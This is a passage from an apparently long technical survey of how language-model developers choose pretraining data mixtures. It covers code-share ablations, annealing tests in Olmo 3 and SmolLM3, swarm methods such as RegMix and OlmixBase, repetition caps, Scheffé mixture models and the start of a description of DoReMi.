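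The kind of code mattered too. The team replaced 10% of a code-only model's training data with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions, which improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 44.9%. In the recipe that continued with ordinary text, the same synthetic data improved programming by 35% but reasoning by only 2%, presumably because ordinary text had already supplied most of what the synthetic code contributed to reasoning.

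Code also helped in a final training phase of 40 billion tokens, which used better data and a falling learning rate. With 20% code, this phase raised reasoning scores by 3.6% and factual knowledge scores by 10.1% compared with skipping the phase. Without code, it raised factual knowledge scores by 3.1% and did not improve reasoning.

Petty and colleagues found more mixed results with models of 374 million parameters. More code improved multi-digit arithmetic, though in the competitive setting only until code made up 40% to 50% of the data. It also helped with translating sentences into a formal notation. On the hard cases in one such test, the fitted line rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code. But more code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at recognising what a speaker implies, and at general knowledge. These losses also appeared in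 the additive setting, where every model was trained on the same amount of English, so a reduction in English data cannot fully explain them.

The team also checked whether code helped on the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large collection of tests. On the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code significantly increased the spread of the effects and improved the best quarter of them, but the average effect did not differ significantly from zero. Code was helping some skills and harming others, so a developer looking only at the average could have wrongly concluded that it made little difference.

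Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team started with the 25% code share recommended by Aryabumi and colleagues but could not reproduce the benefit. At that share, scores fell significantly on the English benchmarks HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). At 10% code, the English scores were no better than with no code. The team still kept the 10% because the model needed to be able to program.

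VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* had quoted Aryabumi and colleagues as expecting their findings to hold for larger models. SmolLM3 is barely larger than their 2.8-billion-parameter models, so size is unlikely to explain the difference in results. A more likely explanation is the text that the code replaced. SmolLM3's web pages came largely from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, so replacing them with code sacrifices more useful text than replacing pages from a broader corpus. The two teams also used different tests, and neither published an experiment that would separate these explanations. Code's benefit to programming is well established, but its benefit to general reasoning seems to depend on what it replaces.

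### English, multilingual and code data at NVIDIA

In 2024, Parmar and colleagues asked more broadly which stages of preparing a corpus produce the gains. They had more than two trillion tokens of English text, multilingual text and code, and trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on 150 to 450 billion tokens, changing one preparation step at a time.

For English, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of raw text averaged 57.18% on common benchmarks. Removing duplicates raised the average to 58.93%, and filtering for quality raised it to 59.50%. When near-copies came from sources of different ages, keeping the older copy gave 60.47% and keeping the newer one gave 58.93%. This difference of 1.54 percentage points was larger than the effect of the quality filter.

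The team then compared ways of setting the weights, using 8-billion-parameter models. For English, UniMax with a limit of one pass over each source scored 67.14%, against 65.85% for weights set by hand. Allowing four passes lowered the UniMax score to 66.61%, probably because there was plenty of fresh text to use instead. UniMax also came first on multilingual data, but by only 0.13 points on one test and 0.25 on another. For code, a method related to temperature sampling that favours the common programming languages scored 20.73% on HumanEval, against 20.12% for UniMax, a difference of one problem out of 164. The difference for English is large enough to guide a developer, but the results for multilingual text and code are compatible with no difference.

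### How developers test a candidate source now

Training a new model from scratch for every candidate source is slow, and many abilities are too weak to measure at the scale of these tests. Open developers now often use annealing, in which they take a model that has completed most or all of its pretraining and briefly continue training it on the candidate while lowering the learning rate. The result applies to the end of training and may not hold for a source meant for the main stage.

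*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the model before Olmo 3, introduced a small annealing experiment called the microanneal, which gave results with fewer than 10 billion tokens. Its experiments with mathematical data suggested that a small share of such data was enough. Two copies of the data also worked better than one. The largest gain came from rewriting a set of mathematics solutions from program code into ordinary language. The team tested on a 200-question sample of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, so each question counted for half a percentage point and only large effects were visible.

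In the standard Olmo 3 version, Ettinger and colleagues mix 5 billion tokens from the candidate source with 5 billion tokens of web pages. They compare the result with the same model annealed on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. They include the web-only run because annealing can improve a model regardless of the data used.

They considered 25 sources of mathematics in 80 microanneals and kept five. These are the reported gains from the five, in percentage points, on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

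| Source | How it was made | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino Math | Reused from OLMo 2 | +38.2 | +10.4 |
| CraneMath | Web pages rewritten by a model | +27.4 | +18.5 |
| TinyMATH (two sources tested together) | New problems modelled on the MATH training set | +13.9 | +13.2 |
| MegaMatt | Web pages rewritten by a model | +13.0 | +8.0 |

These figures compare each model with itself before annealing, not with the web-only run, so they include the effect of annealing itself. Annealing alone is unlikely to account for gains of 20 or 30 points. The gains on MATH from TinyMATH are harder to interpret because TinyMATH consists of variations on the benchmark's training problems.

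The team did use the web-only comparison for general knowledge, and the gains were far smaller. Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions added about 2 points on tests outside science and 3 on MMLU. Reading exercises generated from Wikipedia added nearly 2 points on tests that require a written answer. Of five kinds of synthetic text in NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus, the team kept only the question-and-answer pairs. The other four, including summaries and lists of facts, did worse than natural text.

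Before accepting sources that did well in microanneals, the team put them into a complete midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens and trained on all of it. They then briefly post-trained the resulting model to check that the gains survived in an assistant. They did this in five main rounds and removed test questions from the data before the last one. Two existing maths datasets and one code dataset had done well, but all three had restrictive licences, so the team generated its own versions with other models. Its version of the code dataset raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, about half the original's gain of 10.3.

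Sources for the main stage of pretraining also had to be large enough to matter among trillions of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues reserved small but valuable sources for midtraining.

Hugging Face tested late additions to SmolLM3 in a similar way, starting from a copy of the model saved after about 7 trillion tokens of training. A test of the mathematical dataset MegaMath, for example, used 50 billion tokens, 60% from MegaMath and 40% from the existing mixture. The team's general rule was to accept a change if it improved the abilities they cared about, or brought some other benefit, without doing unacceptable harm elsewhere. They also included scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange for diversity, although these sources had no measurable effect on the scores.

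The SmolLM3 team used its main data tests to choose both the sources and their shares of the mixture. The team compared five ratios of FineWeb-Edu to DCLM, another filtered web corpus, because FineWeb-Edu helped on educational tests and DCLM helped on common-sense tests. An even split, or slightly more FineWeb-Edu, worked best. The team raised the share of languages other than English to 12% without losing English performance. They set mathematics at 3%, since a larger share would have meant more than five passes over the mathematical text.

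More than 100 ablations of all kinds used 115,200 processor-hours, about 42% of the main run's total. Meta compared runs in a similar way to test the effect of training on books, and its results later became evidence in a copyright case.

### Whole corpora against model recipes

A 2026 experiment replaced entire corpora to find out how much of the progress in pretraining came from data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public corpus and one model recipe (an architecture and its training method). The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data.

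The corpora differed, so they could not compare the models by loss. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They trained at five levels of computation. The highest was 10<sup>19</sup> operations, enough to train a model of 300 million parameters on about 5.5 billion tokens. At each level they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. All models used the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

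The researchers expressed improvements as a compute multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computation the old version needs to reach a score}}{\text{computation the new version needs to reach it}}$$

At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had a compute multiplier of 12.0, while changing the model recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. By this measure, better data improved compute efficiency by about three times as much as better models did.

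The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about a third of that computation. They modeled each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the recipe and an effect of the corpus. This model explained 88% of the variation in the scores. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so better data helps an old recipe about as much as a new one. But each combination had only one run, so the remaining 12% could be noise or a real interaction between recipe and corpus.

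Another of their figures seems to conflict with independence. If the gains simply multiplied, moving from the 2019 recipe and corpus to those of 2025 would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 44. The measured improvement from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Gains in score can add up even when savings in computation do not multiply, for instance because further gains become harder as scores rise. The two multipliers describe separate changes, and multiplying them overstates the total.

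The researchers were cautious about extending their results to larger models. Their biggest runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. They think data quality may matter less at that size, because a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good, and because strict filtering would leave too little text to train on without repetition. Many improvements to models were designed to keep very large runs stable or to make finished models cheaper to use, and small experiments don't measure those benefits.

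The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The Pile scored worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer, far larger and more varied. The researchers suggest that its patents, medical papers and code help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and expect that programming tests would have produced very different scores. The same caveat applies to Longpre and colleagues' case for variety, which also rested on question answering. Finally, most of the corpora were different selections from Common Crawl, so the factor of 12 mainly measures better selection and cleaning and is weak evidence of the value of acquiring a new source.

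### Noise, interactions and dose

A matched comparison with enough repetition can show well how replacing one text with another, at a given share of the mixture, changes a score in a model of a given size. Large effects are visible even in a rough comparison, as with the rewritten mathematics in the Olmo tests. The comparison doesn't establish whether the result holds for a much larger model, which a project called DataDecide has examined.

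Smaller effects require repeated runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *σ*, and each side of the comparison has *k* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

An effect should be about twice the standard error of the difference before a developer relies on it. With a *σ* of 0.5 points, comparing single runs can detect a difference of about 1.4 points, and comparing five runs on each side can detect about 0.6. Many decisions about sources depend on differences smaller than that.

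Testing many candidates adds to the problem. If a team tested 80 worthless sources and each had a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck, about two would pass. Tests also tend to overestimate the gains from sources that pass, since good luck helped select them. Full-length tests like those for Olmo 3 offer some protection, but they change several sources at once, so a disappointing result does not reveal which source was responsible.

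Interactions are more expensive to measure. To find out whether two sources *A* and *B* overlap, a developer needs four models: the baseline, the baseline with each source, and the baseline with both. The interaction is

$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(A) - V(B) + V(\text{baseline})$$

In the earlier worked example, with the web as the baseline, the interaction is 54 − 52 − 53 + 40, or −11 points. The separate gains from books and papers sum to 25 points, but adding both sources gains only 14. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes four times as many runs, because the calculation uses four noisy scores instead of two. With ten candidate sources, there would be 45 pairwise interactions to estimate.

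A single comparison also tests only one share of a source. Aryabumi and colleagues would have found code mildly helpful to reasoning if they had tried only 25%, and very harmful if they had tried only 100%. Testing several shares shows how the effect varies with the share, but that relationship may change when the shares of other sources change. Olmo 3's web pages alone had 24 topics, so testing five shares of each would have required 120 runs without testing any combination of changes. For the main pretraining mixture, Ettinger and colleagues instead trained sets of small models, varying many of the shares at once.

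## Experiments that vary all the sources at once

An ablation of one source tests a single change to a single mixture. To compare many sources at many possible shares, developers now usually train a swarm, a set of small proxy models that each learn from a different mixture, and work out statistically what each source contributed to the scores. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a set of random mixtures, train one proxy model on each, and score every model.
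2. Fit a function that predicts the score from the weights in the mixture.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted score, which is usually one that nobody has trained on, and use it for the target model.

Training the swarm takes nearly all the compute. Once the function was fitted, *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) predicted the results of a million mixtures in less than ten seconds of processor time.

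The function can also predict the results of untried ablations. A developer can set a source's weight to zero, scale up the other weights and calculate the expected change in score. The prediction applies to a model of the proxy's size, and its accuracy depends on whether the function has the right form.

### An exponential law

In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a simple formula that fits the results of real training runs. They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of two parts of the Pile: code from GitHub and the web pages known as Pile-CC. On each domain, part of the loss stayed the same whatever the mixture. The rest shrank by a constant fraction for every extra percentage point of that domain in the training data.

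They then added a collection of books and trained on 32 mixtures of the three domains. They fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of the mixtures and tested them on the other eight. The formula they chose predicted the loss on code with an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.876 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. For books and web pages, its errors were below 0.01. Another formula was about as accurate but needed more coefficients.

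The *Olmix* study by Chen and colleagues writes the formula in a slightly shorter form:

$$f(p) = c + \exp(A \cdot p) = c + \exp(A_1 p_1 + A_2 p_2 + \dots + A_m p_m)$$

- *f*(*p*) is the predicted loss, or bits per byte, on one test.
- *p* is the list of weights for the *m* domains.
- *c* is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove.
- *A<sub>j</sub>* describes the effect of domain *j* on the removable part. The lower it is, the more the domain helps.

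Researchers call this form log-linear because the logarithm of the removable part is a linear function of the weights. Ye and colleagues also multiply the exponential by a constant *k*, but adding the logarithm of *k* to every *A<sub>j</sub>* has the same effect because the weights sum to one. For the same reason, a single *A<sub>j</sub>* means little without the others. Moving a share *δ* of the mixture from domain *j* to domain *i* multiplies the removable loss by exp(*δ*(*A<sub>i</sub>* − *A<sub>j</sub>*)), so the effect of a given shift depends on the difference between the two coefficients.

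As an invented example, suppose that on a programming test *c* is 0.5, *A* is 0 for web text and *A* is −2 for code. A model trained only on web text would score 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. With 10% code the score would be 1.32, with 20% it would be 1.17 and with 30% it would be 1.05. Each additional 10 percentage points of code removes 18% of the remaining score above 0.5, so the improvement shrinks from 0.18 to 0.15 to 0.12.

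With only this test, the best mixture would be all code, because the formula for a single test always gives the best score when all the data comes from the domain with the lowest *A*. A balanced mixture is best only when the score combines tests that benefit from different domains. Suppose there is also a general-knowledge test, on which *c* is again 0.5 and *A* is 0 for web text but +1 for code. The average of the two scores is then lowest at 23% code, where the programming score has improved from 1.5 to 1.13 and the knowledge score has worsened from 1.5 to 1.76. Ye and colleagues use a similar method when they have only one loss figure for a varied body of text. They treat the text as a blend of up to 30 hidden parts, give each part its own exponential, and estimate the proportions of the blend together with the other parameters.

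They also fitted the law to five broad groups of text from the Pile. Most groups had little effect on one another, and the loss on each depended mainly on how much of that group was in the training data. But dialogue lowered the loss on web pages, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

To choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. They used RedPajama, a public corpus, as training data and measured loss on the Pile. They estimated each mixture's loss at the target size and 100 billion tokens using standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size and length of training. They then fitted the exponential law to these estimates. The chosen mixture reached the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture in 73% of the training steps. They estimated that the default mixture would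 have needed 48% more training to match the chosen mixture's final loss.

*Aioli* (2024) also found that the exponential law fits well, explaining 99.1% of the variation in loss on average across six sets of training data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that domains share basic skills but need different specialised ones, so that they compete for a model's limited capacity, and derives a different formula from this assumption. Mixtures chosen with this formula gave lower perplexity than those chosen with the exponential law, RegMix and two other methods in all four settings tested. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the exponential law, which otherwise has to be refitted for each size.

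### RegMix

Liu and colleagues assumed no formula and trained 512 proxy models, nominally of one million parameters, on one billion tokens each. The data came from the 17 domains of the Pile that were still available after others were removed over copyright. They drew the mixtures at random around each domain's share of the available text, varying the spread so that some mixtures were nearly even and others consisted mostly of one domain. The 512 runs together took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single model with one billion parameters.

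To predict the scores, they used LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the share of GitHub is above some threshold, so the trees can represent combinations of sources without anyone specifying which ones matter. The team averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted scores to guard against a single lucky prediction.

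The score was the loss on held-out Pile-CC web pages. The team had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide to benchmark results, but across 64 models of one billion parameters, loss on Pile-CC correlated most strongly with most of the benchmarks. LightGBM, fitted only to results from the small models, predicted the order of these 64 models with a rank correlation of 0.97, against 0.88 for a linear function. For the same total computation, training more small models worked better than training each one longer. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

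A billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks. The Pile's original hand-set weights gave 45.1. DoReMi, an earlier method that sets weights using the training losses of a small model, gave 46.8 but used about ten times as much compute as the swarm. Training on Pile-CC alone also gave 46.8, so a developer could have gotten three quarters of the improvement over the hand-set weights without any swarm. The chosen mixture was itself mostly web text. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the method, reports that Pile-CC made up 87% of it.

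Liu and colleagues also tried to lower the loss on Pile-CC by training only on the other domains. RegMix still beat the other methods, so it does not work only by selecting the text most similar to the test data.

### The method behind Olmo 3

By 2025 developers had several swarm methods to choose from and little guidance on how to set them up. RegMix used 512 runs for 17 domains, while Ye and colleagues used 20 for seven. Each method came with its own way of predicting scores and its own evidence of a good fit. Chen and colleagues compared the options while developing Olmo 3 and combined the best ones in an algorithm called OlmixBase:

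1. For *m* domains, draw at least 3(*m* + 1) random mixtures centred on the natural distribution, or natural proportions.
2. Train a small proxy model on each mixture and measure its bits per byte on every test.
3. Fit the log-linear function separately for each test.
4. Choose the mixture with the lowest average prediction, after adding a penalty for straying from the natural proportions and ruling out any mixture that repeats a domain too often.

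With *m* domains, the log-linear function has *m* + 1 unknowns for each test, so a unique answer requires at least *m* + 1 runs. The team tried one to five times this minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With at least three times the minimum, the resulting mixtures were almost as good as the best they found, whatever the number of domains. Three times the minimum is 75 runs for 24 domains, and would be 54 for RegMix's 17. Earlier work had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the number of pairs of domains, which rises much faster than the number of domains.

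The size of the swarm also explains why the earlier studies disagreed about the best function. In tests with 24 web topics, a formula called BiMix predicted best with 25 runs, the log-linear function predicted best with 75 or more, and LightGBM needed more runs than the 118 available. The log-linear function also produced the best mixture for a billion-parameter model.

When the domains were topics within a web corpus, the swarm of proxy models worked better if many of its mixtures left out some topics, but when the domains were whole sources, it worked better if every mixture included all of them. The team suggests this is because some web topics are best excluded, while developers have already selected the sources for their usefulness.

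The final step solves this problem:

$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p_{0,j}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests, *p*<sub>0</sub> the natural proportions, *λ* the strength of the penalty, *k* the maximum number of passes, *N<sub>j</sub>* the number of tokens available in domain *j*, and *R* the token budget.

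Suppose code makes up 5% of the available text and the function recommends a mixture with 40% code. If the token budget equals the amount of available text, training would take eight passes over the code. A repetition cap of four passes would limit code to 20% of the mixture.

Chen and colleagues found that the cap works best when applied only to the final mixture. With that mixture limited to four passes over any domain, a billion-parameter model averaged 0.765 bits per byte. Also applying the cap to the swarm's mixtures worsened the average to 0.786, probably because the proxies then covered too narrow a range of mixtures. Capping only the swarm gave 0.775, and the recommended mixture exceeded the cap with five passes over one domain.

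The cap can change a mixture considerably. As the team relaxed it from two passes to no limit, the share of web pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell. Literature had a larger share under a tight cap mainly because the text on more useful topics had run out. A source's weight in an optimised mixture is therefore a poor measure of its value, because the weight also depends on how much text is available from other sources.

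Without the penalty, a solver can find the exact mixture with the lowest predicted score. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this mixture had the best prediction of those they compared, but a billion-parameter model did better when trained on a mixture chosen with a penalty of *λ* = 0.05. They attribute this to noise in the fitted function and in the extrapolation from small to large models. A prediction can be low because the mixture is good or because the function underestimates its loss, and minimizing the prediction selects for both. Errors are also likely to be larger far from the natural proportions, where the swarm has few models.

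In the code example, the penalty would add 0.007 bits per byte to a mixture with 20% code and 0.028 to one with 40%, if the other domains keep their relative proportions. The larger share is worth choosing only if the function predicts that it lowers the loss by at least the difference, 0.021 bits per byte.

Ettinger and colleagues describe slightly different settings for Olmo 3 itself. They used about five runs per domain, capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes, and started the search from the natural proportions or an earlier mixture. They set the weights in three rounds. The first covered the 24 web topics and the balance between sources. The second varied only the programming languages within code, whose share they fixed at 25% as a working assumption. Code ended up as 6.9% of the final mixture. The third added the academic PDFs, which were divided by topic and were ready much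 later than the other sources.

Compared with natural proportions, the mixture of web topics gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software development. It lowered a billion-parameter model's average across 54 tests by 0.056 bits per byte, though results on 13 of the tests got worse, by at most 0.035. The team had optimised these proportions on an older web corpus because its own was not finished, and expected the same topic preferences to hold for the new one.

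### When the list of sources changes

Developers often add, remove and revise sources while they prepare a model, and training a new swarm after every change would take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the old proportions among the unchanged domains and treat those domains as one, so the new swarm has to cover only this combined domain and the domains that changed.

Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fourth becomes available. If the ratios among the first three stay fixed, there are two unknown weights instead of four, one for the old mixture and one for the new domain. If the best split in a small swarm is 0.4 for the old mixture and 0.6 for the new domain, the new weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

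To test this, the team started with 24 web topics and made five updates like those in a real project. They added 15 programming languages, added six other sources, revised the academic PDFs, removed one source and split the PDFs into topics, ending with 64 domains. They then trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from the final mixtures. The gains below are relative improvements in average bits per byte over a mixture with natural proportions.

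| Method | Proxy runs in total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New swarm after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Freezing all unchanged domains | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freezing most unchanged domains | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keeping old proxy runs and adding new ones | 268 | 11.4% |

Freezing all the unchanged domains kept 95% of the gain with 74% fewer runs. With a similar number of runs, the method that starts from scratch gained only 10.8%. The best mixture from partial freezing matched the final score of training on the natural proportions in about a third of the training steps.

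Reuse works less well when old and new domains affect the same tests. Web pages about software development are worth less once a large collection of code is added, so their old share of the mixture is no longer right. When the team added code, it recalculated that topic's share and kept the proportions among the other topics. The team also proved that, if the log-linear function holds, the loss from reuse is limited by how far the best proportions among the frozen domains have moved and how strongly the frozen and recalculated domains affect the same tests.

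### Repetition that the proxies do not see

Proxy runs are too short to repeat much data. At the final weights, a proxy trained on 3 billion tokens would use about 0.2% of Olmo 3's mathematical web pages, while the full run made 4.5 passes over them. The swarm therefore can't show how much repetition hurts performance, and developers have to set the cap from other experiments.

Zhou and colleagues propose making the short run repeat its data as often as the long one. For a trial at one sixteenth of the target budget, they keep only one sixteenth of each source. Since both the budget and the source shrink by the same factor, the number of passes at any given share stays the same:

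$$\frac{h \times R/16}{N/16} = \frac{h \times R}{N}$$

Here *h* is the source's share, *R* the full budget and *N* the size of the source. With a 1.17-billion-parameter model and the small Wikipedia collection from their earlier comparison, this reduced the error in the recommended share from 85 percentage points to 10. With a similar amount of medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

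For a model with 30 million parameters, the size of the Olmo proxies, the correction instead raised the error on the Wikipedia collection from 25 points to 55. Another remedy is to run ordinary trials at two budgets and extrapolate the trend. For the largest model, this gave an error of 9 points, though the two trials together used 19% of the full token budget for each mixture. All these experiments used a trial model as large as the target model, so they do not show whether matching repetition would help a swarm of much smaller proxies.

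A cap of four passes may also be too strict for a scarce source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, point out that the limit of about four passes comes from experiments that repeated all the training text. In a mixture, only the small source repeats. In more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, they mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics and other text with abundant web pages. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20.

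They replace the hard limit with a gradual one. If a source has *U* different tokens and the model reads it *r* times, it counts as

$$U\left[1 + a\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/a}\right)\right]$$

tokens, where *a* is a constant estimated from the runs. Early passes count almost fully, and later ones add less and less. If *a* were 10, five passes would be worth 4.3 fresh ones, and 20 passes would be worth 9.5. Tokens from the abundant source always count in full.

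Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the scarce kind of text itself. A developer who also cares about other abilities would probably repeat that text fewer times, since every repeated token replaces a fresh one from another source. Sedova and colleagues also found that larger models overfit sooner and do best with fewer passes, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many for a model the size of Olmo 3.

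When a quality filter produces the scarce source, the developer can loosen the filter instead. After 30 billion tokens, a model that repeated the top 1% of a web corpus reached a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, while a model whose selected text came from the 90th to the 99th percentile reached 2.33.

### RegMix as a mixture experiment

RegMix's decision trees predict well, but they do not show which combinations of sources matter. Mao and Du took the public results of its 512 proxies and fitted a model that statisticians have used for mixtures since the 1950s. It is named after the statistician Scheffé, and its second-order form is

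$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i} \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the share of domain *i*. If one domain made up the whole mixture, every other term would vanish and the predicted loss would be *β<sub>i</sub>*. The coefficient *β<sub>ij</sub>* measures how far a mixture of two domains departs from the average of its parts. A negative value means that they do better together than their separate values would predict. In an even mixture of two domains, the product of the shares is a quarter, so the effect on the loss is a quarter of the coefficient.

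With 17 domains there are 17 single terms and 136 pairs. Mao and Du used a method that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left all the single terms and 63 pairs. Of these pairs, 51 had negative coefficients. The four largest all involved Pile-CC:

| Partner of Pile-CC web pages | Coefficient | Effect on loss in an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −2.62 | −0.66 |
| PubMed Central | −2.36 | −0.59 |
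| FreeLaw (court opinions) | −2.31 | −0.58 |
| GitHub | −2.24 | −0.56 |

All four partners looked poor by their single coefficients but improved when combined with web text. Mao and Du conclude that a source's value depends heavily on the other sources in the mixture. They suggest that overlap or competition may explain why some pairs had positive coefficients, such as mathematics problems with medical abstracts at +1.62.

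The web-text results may have another explanation. The score was loss on web pages, and the first web pages in a mixture probably lower that loss much more than later ones. These diminishing returns would produce the same pattern even if all the other sources were interchangeable. Suppose the loss depends only on the share of web text *w*, and equals 5 − 3*w* + 1.5*w*<sup>2</sup>. Because the shares sum to one, *w*<sup>2</sup> equals *w* minus *w* times the combined share of the other sources. A Scheffé model would then give web text a coefficient of 3.5, every other source a coefficient of 5, and every pairing with web text a coefficient of −1.5. The other sources would look poor alone and helpful in combination with web text, although none of them contributed anything.

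The real coefficients differ between partners, so the sources are not all interchangeable. RegMix's mixture also scored slightly better than web text alone. But the figures do not show how much of the benefit comes from arXiv or GitHub and how much from the web text mixed with them.

The individual coefficients need even more caution. The best one belonged to the Enron emails, a very small domain that seldom had a large share in the swarm. Its coefficient corresponds to a model trained only on those emails, a mixture far from most of those tested. Mao and Du warn against reading the coefficients as estimates of how a model trained on a single domain would perform.

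They also tested how well the fitted models ranked mixtures that the swarm had not included. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual losses:

| Method | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single terms only | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Single terms and pairs | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

The single terms alone recover most of the ranking, and adding the pairs improves it. The lead over LightGBM at one billion parameters is based on only 64 models, and the margins of error overlap.

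Mao and Du's last proposal is a way to choose mixtures for the swarm. Random mixtures spread small shares over many domains, whereas a design calculated to make predictions as precise as possible consists mostly of single domains and pairs of domains in equal shares. In simulations, this design ranked mixtures as well as the original swarm did, with about a quarter fewer runs. But Mao and Du generated the simulated results from their own fitted model, so the reduction depends on that model being right. The whole analysis also uses one public dataset with one test, because researchers have varied the mixture systematically in few others.

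### Changing the mixture during training

All these methods choose one mixture for the whole run. Zhao and colleagues extended RegMix to change the mixture during training. RegMix uses only the final loss from each proxy run, while their version, RegMix-D, also uses the losses recorded earlier in the run. Its function predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current point in training, the current loss and the mixture used until that checkpoint. They divide the target run into six segments. The first uses the Pile's hand-set weights, and at the start of each later segment, RegMix-D searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss at the segment's end.

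In the offline version, the program plans the entire schedule in advance and starts each new segment from its own predictions, so errors can accumulate. In the online version, it uses the target model's actual loss, adjusted for the difference in size. This added 0.37% to training time.

Zhao and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens of the Pile and averaged 13 benchmarks:

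| Method | Proxy models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | none | 44.80 |
| DoReMi | not a swarm | 47.10 |
| RegMix | 512 | 47.41 |
| RegMix-D, offline | 128 | 47.93 |
| RegMix-D, online | 128 | 48.15 |
| RegMix-D, offline | 512 | 48.09 |
| RegMix-D, online | 512 | 48.44 |

The best version scored about one point higher than RegMix, and it kept most of that gain with a quarter of the proxies. The team trained each target model only once, so they could not measure how much the averages vary by chance. Every variant, with different numbers of segments, proxy sizes and other settings, scored above RegMix, but all were compared with the same single RegMix run. If that run scored low by chance, every comparison would look too favourable.

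The schedules differed considerably from RegMix's constant 87% of web text. In the offline version, the share of Pile-CC fell to 55.5% early in training and later returned to a high level. This fits the idea that variety helps more early on, but the score was again loss on web pages, so finishing with plenty of web text should help anyway. The program also optimizes only one segment ahead, so it could miss a mixture whose benefits appear later.

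Aioli updates the weights without a separate swarm. It assumes that, over a short stretch of training, the fall in loss on each domain is a linear function of the current weights. This rule explained 94.7% of the variation in the same six settings. Aioli estimates the coefficients while the target model trains and gradually shifts weight towards the domains that help most. Other methods measure how training on each domain would affect loss on a chosen body of text, or train a second network to set the weights.

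There is little evidence on which of these methods is best. Zhao and colleagues compared RegMix-D only with RegMix and DoReMi, because studies of other methods used different corpora, domains, model sizes and benchmarks. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the lack of a standard way to evaluate mixing methods as a problem for the whole field.

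## Estimates made without retraining for every question

A swarm can compare many mixtures at once, but it takes dozens or hundreds of training runs, and adding a source usually requires more. Other methods need only a few runs or a single finished model. DoReMi and DoGE derive mixture weights from the training of one or two small models. Model merging imitates a mixture by combining models trained on separate sources. Data attribution estimates which training documents influenced a model's output. All of these methods replace retraining with an assumption, so the best evidence about them comes from experiments that also retrained some models and compared the results.

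### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted to set mixture weights without using any benchmark. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture, such as the Pile's hand-set weights.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, and adjust the domain weights during its training.
3. Average the weights over all the training steps, and train the large model on a mixture with those averages.

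In the second step, the program samples every domain equally and calculates each domain's excess loss. This is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text, with tokens on which the proxy already does better counting as zero. The program then raises the weights of domains with a large excess loss:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

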